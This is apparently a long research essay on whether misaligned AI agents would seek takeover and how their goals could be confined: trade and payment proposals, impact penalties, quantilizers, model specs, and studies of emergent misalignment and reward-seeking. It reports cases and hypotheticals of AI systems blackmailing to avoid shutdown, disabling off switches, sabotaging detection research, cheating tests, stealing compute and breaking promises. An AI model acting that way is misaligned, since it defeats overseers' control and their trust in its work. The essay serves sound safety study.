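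Even an easy takeover might not appeal to an AI that cared about several things. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with their family and to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would make them slightly surer of the paperclip, but they would have to leave home for a month to hack and build infrastructure. They would probably stay home. An AI may also dislike what the available takeover would produce, like someone who wants to rule a flourishing kingdom but can conquer it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons.

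A defender of the classic argument can reply that a sufficiently powerful AI could get the paperclip without giving up family time, and take the kingdom without ruining it. As Carlsmith points out, this assumes an even more powerful AI. But neither example applies well to the test-passing agent, which has no family and doesn't care what else a takeover ruins as long as the repository survives.

Carlsmith also questions how easily an AI could find a way around its inhibitions. An AI that refuses only to kill could still do a great deal of harm, but it would have fewer options if it also refused to hack, manipulate people or do anything its developers would object to at the time. How much these inhibitions limit the AI depends on whether developers can make them reliable.

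It is uncertain whether any AI will have such an advantage. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible if AI capabilities increase very quickly. Even then, he expects that slightly weaker AIs will already have improved security and will be helping to monitor the new one, and that rival companies' AIs will not be far behind. As Barak and Edelman also suggested, AIs with short-term goals could do some of the security and monitoring work.

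But several AIs might be able to take over together when none could do so alone. Carlsmith notes that AIs with different goals would have to share what they gained, so each would get less. An AI that wanted the whole world's resources would lose a lot by sharing, but test-passing agents need so little that they would lose almost nothing. For the same reason, each would have little to gain by joining.

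### Trade instead of conflict

The day after Carlsmith posted *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* in July 2024, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote with Gillen) commented that it left out his main reason for being less worried about takeover. He argued that violence has serious downsides, and that an AI could instead work, trade and get rich legally. Even if takeover were easy, the AI would compare it with what it could buy peacefully. An AI that wanted paperclips might calculate that conquering the world would get it one fewer paperclip than peaceful means would.

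Barnett also thought history counted against the usual argument. If powerful agents had good reason to overthrow anyone who didn't share their values, there should have been far more violent takeovers. Almost no one else on Earth fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world hasn't violently disempowered him.

Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that competing agents with different values can both expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. Suppose an AI and humanity each have a 50 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the world's resources. Fighting would give each an expected 45 percent of the original resources, so both would do better with an equal split.

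However, the terms depend on who would win a war. If the AI has a 99 percent chance of winning, it can expect to get about 89 percent of the resources by fighting and has no reason to accept less. A peaceful agreement could then leave humanity with a tenth of the world and very little say over the rest.

Thompson (2025) uses an economic model to argue that a misaligned superintelligence seeking resources would often not take everything. If people could flee to a rival AI, competition would restrain it. If they had nowhere to go, it would still benefit from their future output, so it would have a reason to keep them productive. Even an AI with no long-term stake might trade with people on credit if they could withhold what they hadn't yet produced. These are reasons to expect something better than destruction, but when people have nowhere to go, the AI in the model is a "rational autocrat",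 so the takeover has already happened.

One reply to Barnett was that he was really denying that takeover would be easy, since the drawbacks and risks he described count as difficulties. Barnett answered that an easy takeover could still be irrational, because the advantage of takeover over compromise might shrink as takeover got easier. In the inequality, *N* could rise along with *p*. This is more plausible for an AI that can own property and enforce contracts than for one that has only what its developers choose to give it.

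The same critic pointed out that a takeover needn't be violent or illegal. AIs might invent an ideology so persuasive that people willingly gave up everything for it, or get permission to build self-replicating factories whose waste heat boiled the oceans. Barnett regarded the factories as violent and probably unlawful, but he conceded that his comment didn't address a peaceful, lawful transfer of control. If people could never reverse such a transfer, it would still be a takeover in the sense used here. His argument is therefore better evidence that AIs would avoid war than that they would avoid takeover.

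Another commenter expected a misaligned AI to place almost no value on the peaceful alternatives, because its values would barely overlap with ours. It would look for plans that seemed harmless but shifted power towards it. This worry is reasonable for an AI that wants to turn everything into paperclips, since people will stop it long before it finishes, but less so for the test-passing agent, because its owners want the tests to pass too.

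Trade could also help the stuck agent if more computing power would solve its problem. Suppose its owners let it rent machines, which raises *N* from 0.01 to 0.4. Takeover would then need an 80 percent chance of success instead of 2 percent. But if the task is impossible by honest means, there may be nothing useful to buy.

### Goals that are cheap to satisfy

Developers could also raise *N* deliberately by giving an AI what it wants, if that is something easy to provide, like a high score. Redwood Research proposes doing this as long as the developers don't catch the AI undermining their control.

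To find out how large a payment is enough, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99 percent chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. They would adjust the payment until the AI had no preference. If the best it could hope for is worth 1 and getting caught is worth 0, the payment is then worth 0.99. If the AI is sure of receiving the payment, takeover is worthwhile only with a better than 99 percent chance of success. If it thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that the developers will keep their promise, the threshold falls to about 59 percent.

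The main obstacle is finding out what an AI wants. When Redwood's author tried a version of this on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having its own preferences. Satisfied AIs might also work less hard. An agent guaranteed its reward might give up after the tests failed repeatedly, although Redwood thinks further training could fix this. The owners of the test-passing agent could satisfy it completely by deleting every test it couldn't pass, but then they wouldn't get working code.

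An AI that also has an ambitious goal is more dangerous. Suppose that 90 percent of its misaligned motivation is a desire for things developers can easily provide, and 10 percent is a desire for long-term power. Once it has those things, the desire for power may determine what it does next. It would still have a reason to avoid getting caught, since developers could stop providing them. But Redwood accepts that developers would sometimes be better off not providing them at all.

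Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before, whatever their final goals are. An AI that instead valued resources in proportion to their quantity, and had a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe, would want more than half the universe to cooperate.

Thornley and MacAskill give the example of an AI that values *w* dollars' worth of resources at

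*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*).

The utility *u*(*w*) can never exceed 1, however large *w* gets. A 50 percent chance of ruling the universe is therefore worth about 0.5, assuming that failure leaves the AI with nothing. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will pay it *x* dollars for cooperating. It will cooperate if 0.51 × *u*(*x*) is greater than 0.5, and a payment of $394 is enough to meet that condition. If the AI discounts future payments by 10 percent a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day. Even an AI ten thousand times less averse to risk would need only about $3.94 million.

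If the training worked, it would give an AI with a world-spanning goal some of the modesty of one with a satiable goal. But too much risk aversion can make an AI prefer a small, nearly certain theft to a larger, less certain payment. Thornley and MacAskill compare a 51 percent chance of a $394 payment with a 99 percent chance of stealing $10. The AI in their example would cooperate, but a much more risk-averse one would steal. The stuck coding agent prefers borrowing a machine to conquering the world for much the same reason. A small gain is nearly enough for it, so it cares mostly about the chance of success.

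Payment also stops working once an AI is more confident of taking over than of getting paid. Thornley and MacAskill expect this to be a problem with extremely powerful AIs. They hope to make deals with less powerful ones first, paying them to reveal any misaligned goals and to help make their successors safe.

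## Whether a goal can be confined by design

Paying an AI to cooperate doesn't change its goals. Developers could instead try to limit the goal itself, so that an agent fixes one repository and leaves everything else alone. A purely local goal achieves only the first part, because an agent that cares only about the repository has no reason to spare anything outside it that it can use.

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives examples of what a powerful AI could do if it were indifferent to everything outside its goal. It could filter the spam in one email account by shutting down the internet, or cure a person's cancer by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems about regions and resources are a formal version of this point.

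If designers want an agent to leave the outside world as it is, they have to include that world in the agent's goal, which is then, strictly speaking, no longer local. This creates a new danger, because an agent that wanted the world to stay exactly as it is would have a reason to stop people from changing it. Designers therefore need an agent that limits its own effects, which requires a way to tell which effects are its own.

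### Measuring an AI's impact

Armstrong and Levinstein propose giving the AI the goal

*U* = *u* − *μR*.

Here *u* is the task, *R* measures the AI's impact on the world, and *μ* sets how much impact counts against success. In this proposal, *u* should have a maximum that the AI can easily get close to. Otherwise the AI might accept an enormous impact for an even larger gain in *u*.

They measure impact against a world in which the AI never switched on. To make this comparison meaningful, they imagine that the signal to start the AI has a tiny chance of getting lost. The AI can then compare what it expects if the signal arrives (*X*) with what it would expect if the signal got lost (¬*X*).

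Almost anything an AI does will change the future somehow. In one of their examples, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on election day, and this swings a very close election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count that as high impact, since the AI couldn't have predicted it. So they compare probabilities. They would choose millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and write *V* for a complete list of their values. One possible measure of impact is then

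*R* = the largest value of |P(*V* | *X*) − P(*V* | ¬*X*)| for any list *V*.

The idea is that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing many of these measurements, but could repair a program without predictably disturbing any. However, with a billion measurements, any complete list of results is extremely improbable whether or not the AI is on, so this formula's largest difference in probability could be close to zero even if the AI had changed the world drastically. Armstrong and Levinstein offer several other measures, including how much evidence a future observer would need to work out that the AI had ever existed.

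Even with a good measure of impact, someone has to choose *μ*. The obvious method is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might have no effect, and the next might take the AI straight past useful behaviour to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe setting that lets the AI be useful. If news that the AI had done anything would influence economic policy or the future of AI research, every useful action would have a large impact.

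An AI designed to have little impact would also avoid large effects that people want, so researchers have looked for ways to exempt those effects. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and two AIs, Alice and Bob, each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Alice cares only about what happens if Bob is switched off, and Bob only about what happens if Alice is. A laser with only one correct coordinate misses, so each can give the right answer and still expect almost no impact in the case it cares about. When both are on, the laser has both coordinates and can save the planet. But the arrangement breaks down if Alice and Bob are robots that can walk around and notice each other.

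### Penalising changes in what an agent could do

Victoria Krakovna and her co-authors proposed a more practical measure in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They define the reachability of a state as the highest expected value of *γ*^*N* that any strategy can achieve, where *N* is the number of steps needed to reach it and *γ* is slightly below 1. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all possible states, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing.

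Suppose *γ* is 0.99 and a coding agent moves a file that would take ten steps to put back. The reachability of the original arrangement falls from 1 to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If the agent deletes the only copy, reachability falls to 0. The measure therefore penalises irreversible changes most, without anyone having to list them in advance. However, calculating it requires the reachability of every state from every other, and even a 300-bit file, about 38 characters long, has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

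In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli replace this enormous set of states with a small set of other goals. Turner is the researcher whose theorem about power Thorstad criticises. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an agent for changing how well it *could* pursue these auxiliary goals if it tried. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most that the agent could expect to achieve of goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. Then

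penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*).

*R* is the reward for the task, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The scale is usually the total amount of the auxiliary goals that the agent could achieve if it first did nothing, so the units of those goals don't matter.

The vertical bars mean that the penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent that expects its owners to switch it off can achieve far more of almost any goal by hiding from them, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that gain. Since power is whatever helps with a wide range of goals, AUP comes close to penalising power itself.

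AUP was tested in five tiny grid worlds. In one, an ordinary learning agent took the shortest route to its goal and pushed a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. In another, it bumped into a person. A version of AUP that planned ahead avoided the side effects in all five worlds, one of which was disabling the off switch, even though its auxiliary goals were random. In the crate world, as few as five random goals were enough. This suggests that many goals depend on the same things, and that an agent can therefore preserve people's options without knowing what they want. But these agents had perfect models of worlds that contained only a handful of objects.

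### What the penalty would do to a coding agent

The test-passing agent shows where such a penalty is strong and where it is weak. Suppose its auxiliary goals include keeping another team's project running and producing as many animated films as possible. Seizing the company's data centres would greatly change its ability to do both. The figures below are invented and generously assume that a takeover is certain to succeed.

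| Action | Chance of passing if work is going well | Chance of passing if stuck | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work honestly | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Use another team's machines without permission | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.2 |
| Take over | 0.999 | 0.5 | 3 |

With no penalty, both agents would choose takeover. If *λ* is 0.5, the agent whose work is going well values honest work at 0.98 − 0.005 = 0.975 and takeover at 0.999 − 1.5 = −0.501. Any *λ* from 0.06 to 97 would make this agent work honestly, so its developers would not need to choose *λ* precisely.

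The same *λ* of 0.06 would also stop the stuck agent from preferring takeover, but the agent would steal the computing time instead. Theft is worth 0.36 − 0.2*λ* to it and honest work 0.01 − 0.01*λ*. Theft remains the best option until *λ* reaches 1.8, by which time honest work is worth less than doing nothing. As its developers raise the penalty, the agent therefore goes straight from stealing to sitting idle. Armstrong and Levinstein feared this kind of jump, though here the dangerous behaviour is only petty theft.

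These numbers depend on the agent estimating the penalty correctly. They also depend on the auxiliary goals being ones that more power would help the agent achieve, which is likely for making films but not for keeping one light bulb on.

### Compared with what?

Every one of these penalties needs a baseline, and each of the natural choices can encourage some strange behaviour.

| Baseline | What can go wrong | How a coding agent might do it |
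|---|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The agent stops changes that others are making | It blocks its colleagues' edits |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work | It repairs a security flaw, collects its reward and puts the flaw back |
| The world if the agent does nothing at this step | The agent ignores some delayed effects | It gradually disables the program that monitors it |

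Turner and colleagues observed the first two problems in their tests. One agent interfered with a pallet that was already moving harmlessly across a factory. Another earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, then put it back so that it broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase kept adding to the agent's penalty.

Their preferred baseline, doing nothing at the current step, avoids both mistakes. But it can make the penalty for disabling an off switch far too small. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, each step is worth 0.996 times the one before, and the agent can disable the switch at either of two steps. If it does so now, it can expect a total of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step and get 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though the agent would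 get almost nothing if it never disabled the switch.

The version of AUP that passed all five tests left the switch alone because it compared stretches of doing nothing that were long enough to include the shutdown. A simpler version without the longer comparison disabled the switch. The relative reachability agent also disabled it, because it was not penalised for gains, and it put the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues expect it would have passed with their baseline and a penalty on gains, so their results favour those two choices more than the rest of their method.

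AUP can also fail to penalise harm done through other agents, because it measures only what the agent it is applied to could do. Suppose the coding agent writes a second program that is determined to make the tests pass and won't take orders from anyone. The second program could seize a data centre without making the first agent any better able to make films. The penalty would apply only if the second program interfered with the first agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals.

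Low-impact AIs could also have a large impact together, even if none would alone. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but they call this a patch. They point out that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may happen long before the idea is safe.

### Choosing from ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different approach that doesn't require a measure of impact. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market, whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash. If it searches for the most profitable strategy, it might well find one that causes a crash. Taylor's "quantilizer" instead starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a human trader might take, ranks them by how well they would serve its goal, and picks one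 at random from the best fraction *q*.

This limits how much more harm it can do than someone acting in the ordinary way. If ordinary behaviour includes action *a* with probability *P*(*a*), the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most *P*(*a*)/*q*. For any kind of harm, adding up all the actions that might cause it gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ expected harm from ordinary behaviour / *q*.

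Suppose *q* is 0.01 and one in a million ordinary actions causes a disaster. Out of a million actions, the quantilizer chooses from the best 10,000. In the worst case the disastrous action is among them, and the quantilizer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it. If that action ranked first, a maximiser would pick it every time. The bound holds even for harms that nobody has thought of, which a list of forbidden actions would miss.

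A quantilizing broomstick would fill the cauldron much as a good apprentice does. It might spill some water, but it would be very unlikely to flood the workshop, because apprentices hardly ever do.

The bound is much less reassuring when the harm is common. Suppose 1 in 200 changes that human programmers make to a difficult repository passes the tests by disabling them. If few honest changes pass, all the cheats could be in the top 1 percent, and a quantilizer choosing from that 1 percent would cheat half the time. A quantilizer would therefore protect people far better from takeover, which no human programmer has achieved, than from ordinary cheating.

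Small risks also accumulate. An agent that takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of disaster on each of a thousand separate jobs has about a 10 percent chance of causing at least one. If it quantilizes each step of a job separately, the bounds multiply and no longer offer any protection, because a particular sequence of ten steps could become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. Developers could avoid this by having the agent choose among complete plans, but they would then need a realistic range of such plans to start from.

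The same bound applies to success, which a quantilizer can make at most 1/*q* times as likely. If one in a trillion ordinary plans would produce Yudkowsky's identical strawberries, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 has at most a one in ten billion chance of producing them. Lowering *q* to a trillionth might solve the problem, but the bound would then allow a one in a trillion harm to become certain. Quantilizers are best suited to work that people can already do reasonably well, which includes a lot of programming but not the tasks that seemed to call for an extremely powerful AI.

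### Tests on language-model agents

AUP was hard to apply to large systems because it required calculating how well an agent could pursue each auxiliary goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead uses scores from a group of overseers, which could be smaller language models or simple safety checks. An agent proposes several actions, and each overseer scores them along with a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing. The more an action's scores differ from the baseline's, the larger its penalty. The system then chooses the action with the highest value after subtracting *λ* times the penalty.

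They also adjust *λ* automatically. If ℓ is 1 after a harmful action and 0 after a safe one, and *α* is the rate of harm that people are willing to accept, the rule is

new *λ* = old *λ* + *η*(ℓ − *α*),

where *η* sets the size of the adjustment. If *α* is 5 percent, one harmful action raises *λ* by 0.95*η* and each safe action lowers it by 0.05*η*. It takes 19 safe actions to cancel out one harmful action, so the long-run rate settles at no more than one in twenty. Overman and Bayati prove that this works even if an adversary chooses the situations, provided that the baseline action is safe.

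They tested the method on a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects, using an agent they had deliberately misaligned. Weaker overseers constrained the agent. In MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games that records unethical behaviour, the method greatly reduced violations while preserving the agent's reward. In both cases the rate of violations was close to the chosen target.

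These results are much closer to real use than crates and vases, but the method restricts an agent's choices without changing its goals, so the misaligned programmer remained misaligned. The guarantee also applies only to an average, and *λ* rises only if someone notices each harmful action. This is reasonable for bad code, because a company will see many examples of it, but a takeover would need to happen only once, and there might be nobody left who could adjust *λ*.

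### Limits written in words

Developers of current AI systems mostly state limits in ordinary language and train their models to follow them. The most detailed rules about scope are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under these rules, an assistant should agree with the user on which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask before it starts working on its own. For a business trip to London, for example, it might propose a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for completing the bookings. It must keep to the agreed scope even if going further seems to benefit the user, although it can ask for permission.

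Several of these rules resemble the mathematical proposals. The assistant should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and favour actions that are easy to undo. Every scope needs a "shutdown timer", and when it runs out the assistant stops until someone approves a new scope. Any other agents it employs must work within the same limits, which addresses the problem of the second program. The baseline is roughly what the user would expect, and a language model may be better at judging that than people are at writing a formula for it.

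OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue self-preservation or gather computing power as ends in themselves, but they may consider these when strictly necessary for following instructions. That rule alone wouldn't stop the coffee robot, which would preserve itself only to follow its instructions. A separate rule constrains models more by prohibiting hacking, deception and acquiring resources unless someone with the authority has explicitly allowed them.

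Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to have a strong tendency towards conventional, expected behaviour, partly because a series of plausible steps can lead to a harmful conclusion. If Claude discovers during a task that its employer is committing fraud, it should generally raise concerns or decline to continue, and avoid anything more drastic. This preference for conventional behaviour is similar in spirit to quantilizing. But Anthropic also wants Claude to care about people and to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, so the restraint comes, rather than from a small goal, from values that reach well beyond the task.

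Published tests don't make clear how well models keep to limits of scope. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the text-only parts of the *Model Spec*. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. The prompts were mostly simple, everyday requests, and another AI graded the answers. The published set didn't yet cover agents acting on their own, which OpenAI tests internally, so a high score is weak evidence of whether a coding agent would use someone else's machines without permission.

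The available evidence on agents is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card* reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks, though still rarely. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in realistic browsing and office environments, GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. So greater capability doesn't always bring worse behaviour, and the tendency can rise or fall from one model to the next.

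Some failures may happen because nobody stated the limits. OpenAI reports that the agents in one security test had internet access but no explicit instructions about how they could use it. The UK's AI Security Institute considers this a possible cause of the agents' unsanctioned actions. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI argues that developers should publish how closely their models follow their model specs, the documents that describe intended behaviour, and how they ensure it.

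Clearer wording can't solve the whole problem, because a model may follow a rule in training without learning the goal behind it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and behave differently in new situations. A coding agent that had always stayed inside its repository might have learned to respect the boundary, or it might have learned only that crossing it had never been useful.

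## Whether goals trained on local tasks stay local

Developers can't write a limited goal directly into a neural network, so they train it on tasks and hope it learns the goal they intended. Nearly all of these tasks are local, meaning that the system works on one problem in one environment and receives one score. An agent could complete a million such tasks without revealing whether it had goals beyond them. To find out, researchers change something after training and observe what the system does.

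### Wrong goals, wider goals and habits

The key-collecting agent that Thorstad mentions came from a 2022 experiment by Langosco and co-workers. They rewarded an agent for opening chests in mazes that had more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When they moved it to mazes with more keys than chests, it went on collecting keys it couldn't use. Another agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Both are examples of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

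These goals were wrong, but no broader than the intended ones. Nothing outside the maze served the key collector's goal. InstructGPT, by contrast, kept the intended goal when it followed instructions in French.

A habit can also spread to new tasks, which may look like a wider goal from the outside. Suppose the test-passing agent has worked on thousands of difficult repositories and has learned to search for passwords whenever it gets stuck. It might do the same when someone asks it to book a flight. It would still want only to book the flight, but would use any means it could find. If it had instead come to want tests to pass everywhere, it would have a reason to look for passwords even when nobody had given it any work.

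The habit can cause spillover in any job, and could do a lot of damage in a big one, but it gives the agent no reason to act between jobs. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" loosely enough to cover both habits like this and goals that do give an agent a reason to act between jobs. Its example of a motivation is that opening brackets in code should have closing ones, which is not a plan for the future. So showing that training gave an AI a new motivation doesn't show that it gave the AI a wider goal.

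### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and co-workers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training, called fine-tuning, on about 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaw. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. About 20 percent of its answers to a selection of open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, were misaligned, and some recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

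Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. It shows that training on a very local task can make a model talk about takeover, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has takeover as a goal. The model gave acceptable answers most of the time, and nobody showed that it consistently chose actions that would bring it power.

The team also ran a version in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The model had apparently learned less from the code itself than from what writing it secretly implied about the assistant.

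Later that year, MacDiarmid and co-workers found a similar effect in coding environments Anthropic uses for training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved in other settings too. When they asked it to help with research on detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 percent of the time.

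An agent that cared only about today's score would have little reason for this sabotage, because a better detector would mainly threaten its later cheating. The sabotage could therefore be a sign of a wider goal, but it could also come from a model that has learned to act like a villain without working towards any particular outcome.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. A habit of exploiting tests can therefore spread through a whole class of tasks without making the model hostile towards people. This remedy may be less complete than it looks, because Dubiński and co-workers reported in 2026 that common treatments for emergent misalignment can hide the misalignment until a particular cue appears in the prompt.

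### Good behaviour that doesn't spread

Bad behaviour spreads easily, but Anthropic has found that the spread of good behaviour depends heavily on how it is taught.

In 2025 Anthropic showed that AI models from several developers would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to prevent their shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested it in three kinds of invented dilemma, measuring how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The sizes below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

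| Further training | Size of training set | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining the bait in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI discussing its ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples resembled the test much less than the other examples did, because the user faced the difficult choice and Claude only discussed it. Training on them still worked as well as training on a set 28 times larger. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had revised each answer to fit the constitution Anthropic wrote for it, and when the researchers skipped this step, the rate was 19 percent.

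Training on dilemmas similar to the test improved the test results but not the results of separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A low rate of misbehavior on a test may therefore show only that the developers taught the model to pass that test.

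Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem came from a gap in Claude 4's safety training, almost all of which consisted of conversations without tools. When Claude worked as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned earlier from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations made it behave substantially better as an agent, even though the tools were useless for what the user wanted.

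The same training can also generalise differently in different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models synthetic documents about their intended behaviour before fine-tuning them. Models given different documents could end up with different values after identical fine-tuning. If the scope of a model's goals can vary in the same way, nobody can tell how far an agent's goals reach from its training tasks alone.

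Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, is more pessimistic about alignment training in general. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to confine an agent by teaching it to respect boundaries. A rule against using other people's machines has to work wherever the agent might be tempted to use them, but the temptation may generalise to more situations than the rule does.

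### What varied training selects for

These experiments mostly used small, specialised training sets. The reinforcement learning used to train modern coding agents is much larger in scale and covers many kinds of task, so it may have different effects.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Let *z* be how strongly an attempt at a task shows some trait, and *w* how much weight training gives that attempt because of its reward. Then

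change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / average *w*.

The first term, selection, is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to earn more reward. The second term covers changes in the trait as it passes from one round to the next.

Suppose an agent looks for the grading program in 40 percent of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 70 percent of the time and the others 50 percent, for an average of 58 percent. The covariance between searching and success is 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.048. If training copies each attempt in proportion to its success and nothing else changes, the share that looks for the grading program rises by 0.048/0.58, or about 8 percentage points, to 48 percent. The equation holds whether or not the search caused the success. Perhaps the agent also plans more carefully in those attempts and succeeds because of the planning, but training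 would still make the search more common.

The researchers tested the equation by tracking features of a model's internal activity as it learned to solve school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which the feature changed, but not with how far or how smoothly it changed. This supports using the equation to keep track of changes in features, but doesn't show whether any of those features was part of a goal.

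Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have developed a related framework for measuring why traits become more common during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose developers run 10,000 training attempts. A trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 chances to earn a reward if they spread the attempts evenly over ten environments, but only ten chances if they spread them over 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere gets all 10,000 chances in both cases. *Physics of RL* explores this in a toy model and finds that reward-seeking can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is varied enough. If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer,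 training needs to be roughly ten times as varied for this to happen.

Varied training is a good reason to expect broad *strategies*. "Find out what earns a high score here, and do that" works in so many environments because "here" refers to a different environment each time. But the score in one environment usually doesn't depend on what happens in the others, so an agent gains nothing during training by caring about them. Varied training therefore puts much more pressure on an agent to seek a high score in whichever environment it is in than to want high scores in all of them at once.

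### Measuring who a model is working for

As long as the automated process that scores a model's work (its grader) rewards what users want, a model that tries to get a high score behaves the same as one that tries to help its users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart.

They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy read that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code, while users preferred single ones. The other copy read the opposite. If *R*₁ is how often the first copy uses double quotation marks, and *R*₂ is how often the second does, then a positive gap

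*R*₁ − *R*₂

means that the model tends to side with the grader. The researchers needed the conflict because a model that had only learned the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. They also put the beliefs into the model through training, rather than in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a prompt about graders as a test.

To check the method, they trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

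They then examined four checkpoints, or copies saved at different stages, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities without any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The results changed relatively little when the conflict was between two of those other parties.

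Because quotation marks are harmless, the researchers also tested a more consequential behavior. A supervisor asked the model to promise not to use an editing tool it needed to finish its task. The documents either described the grader as rewarding task completion and OpenAI's leadership as valuing honesty, or described the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke promise if the grader rewards honesty |
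|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference is easier to compare in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The late checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise were 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, in the first case and 0.09/0.91, or about 0.1, in the second. Its beliefs about the grader multiplied the odds by about 68, while the early checkpoint's beliefs only doubled its odds. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

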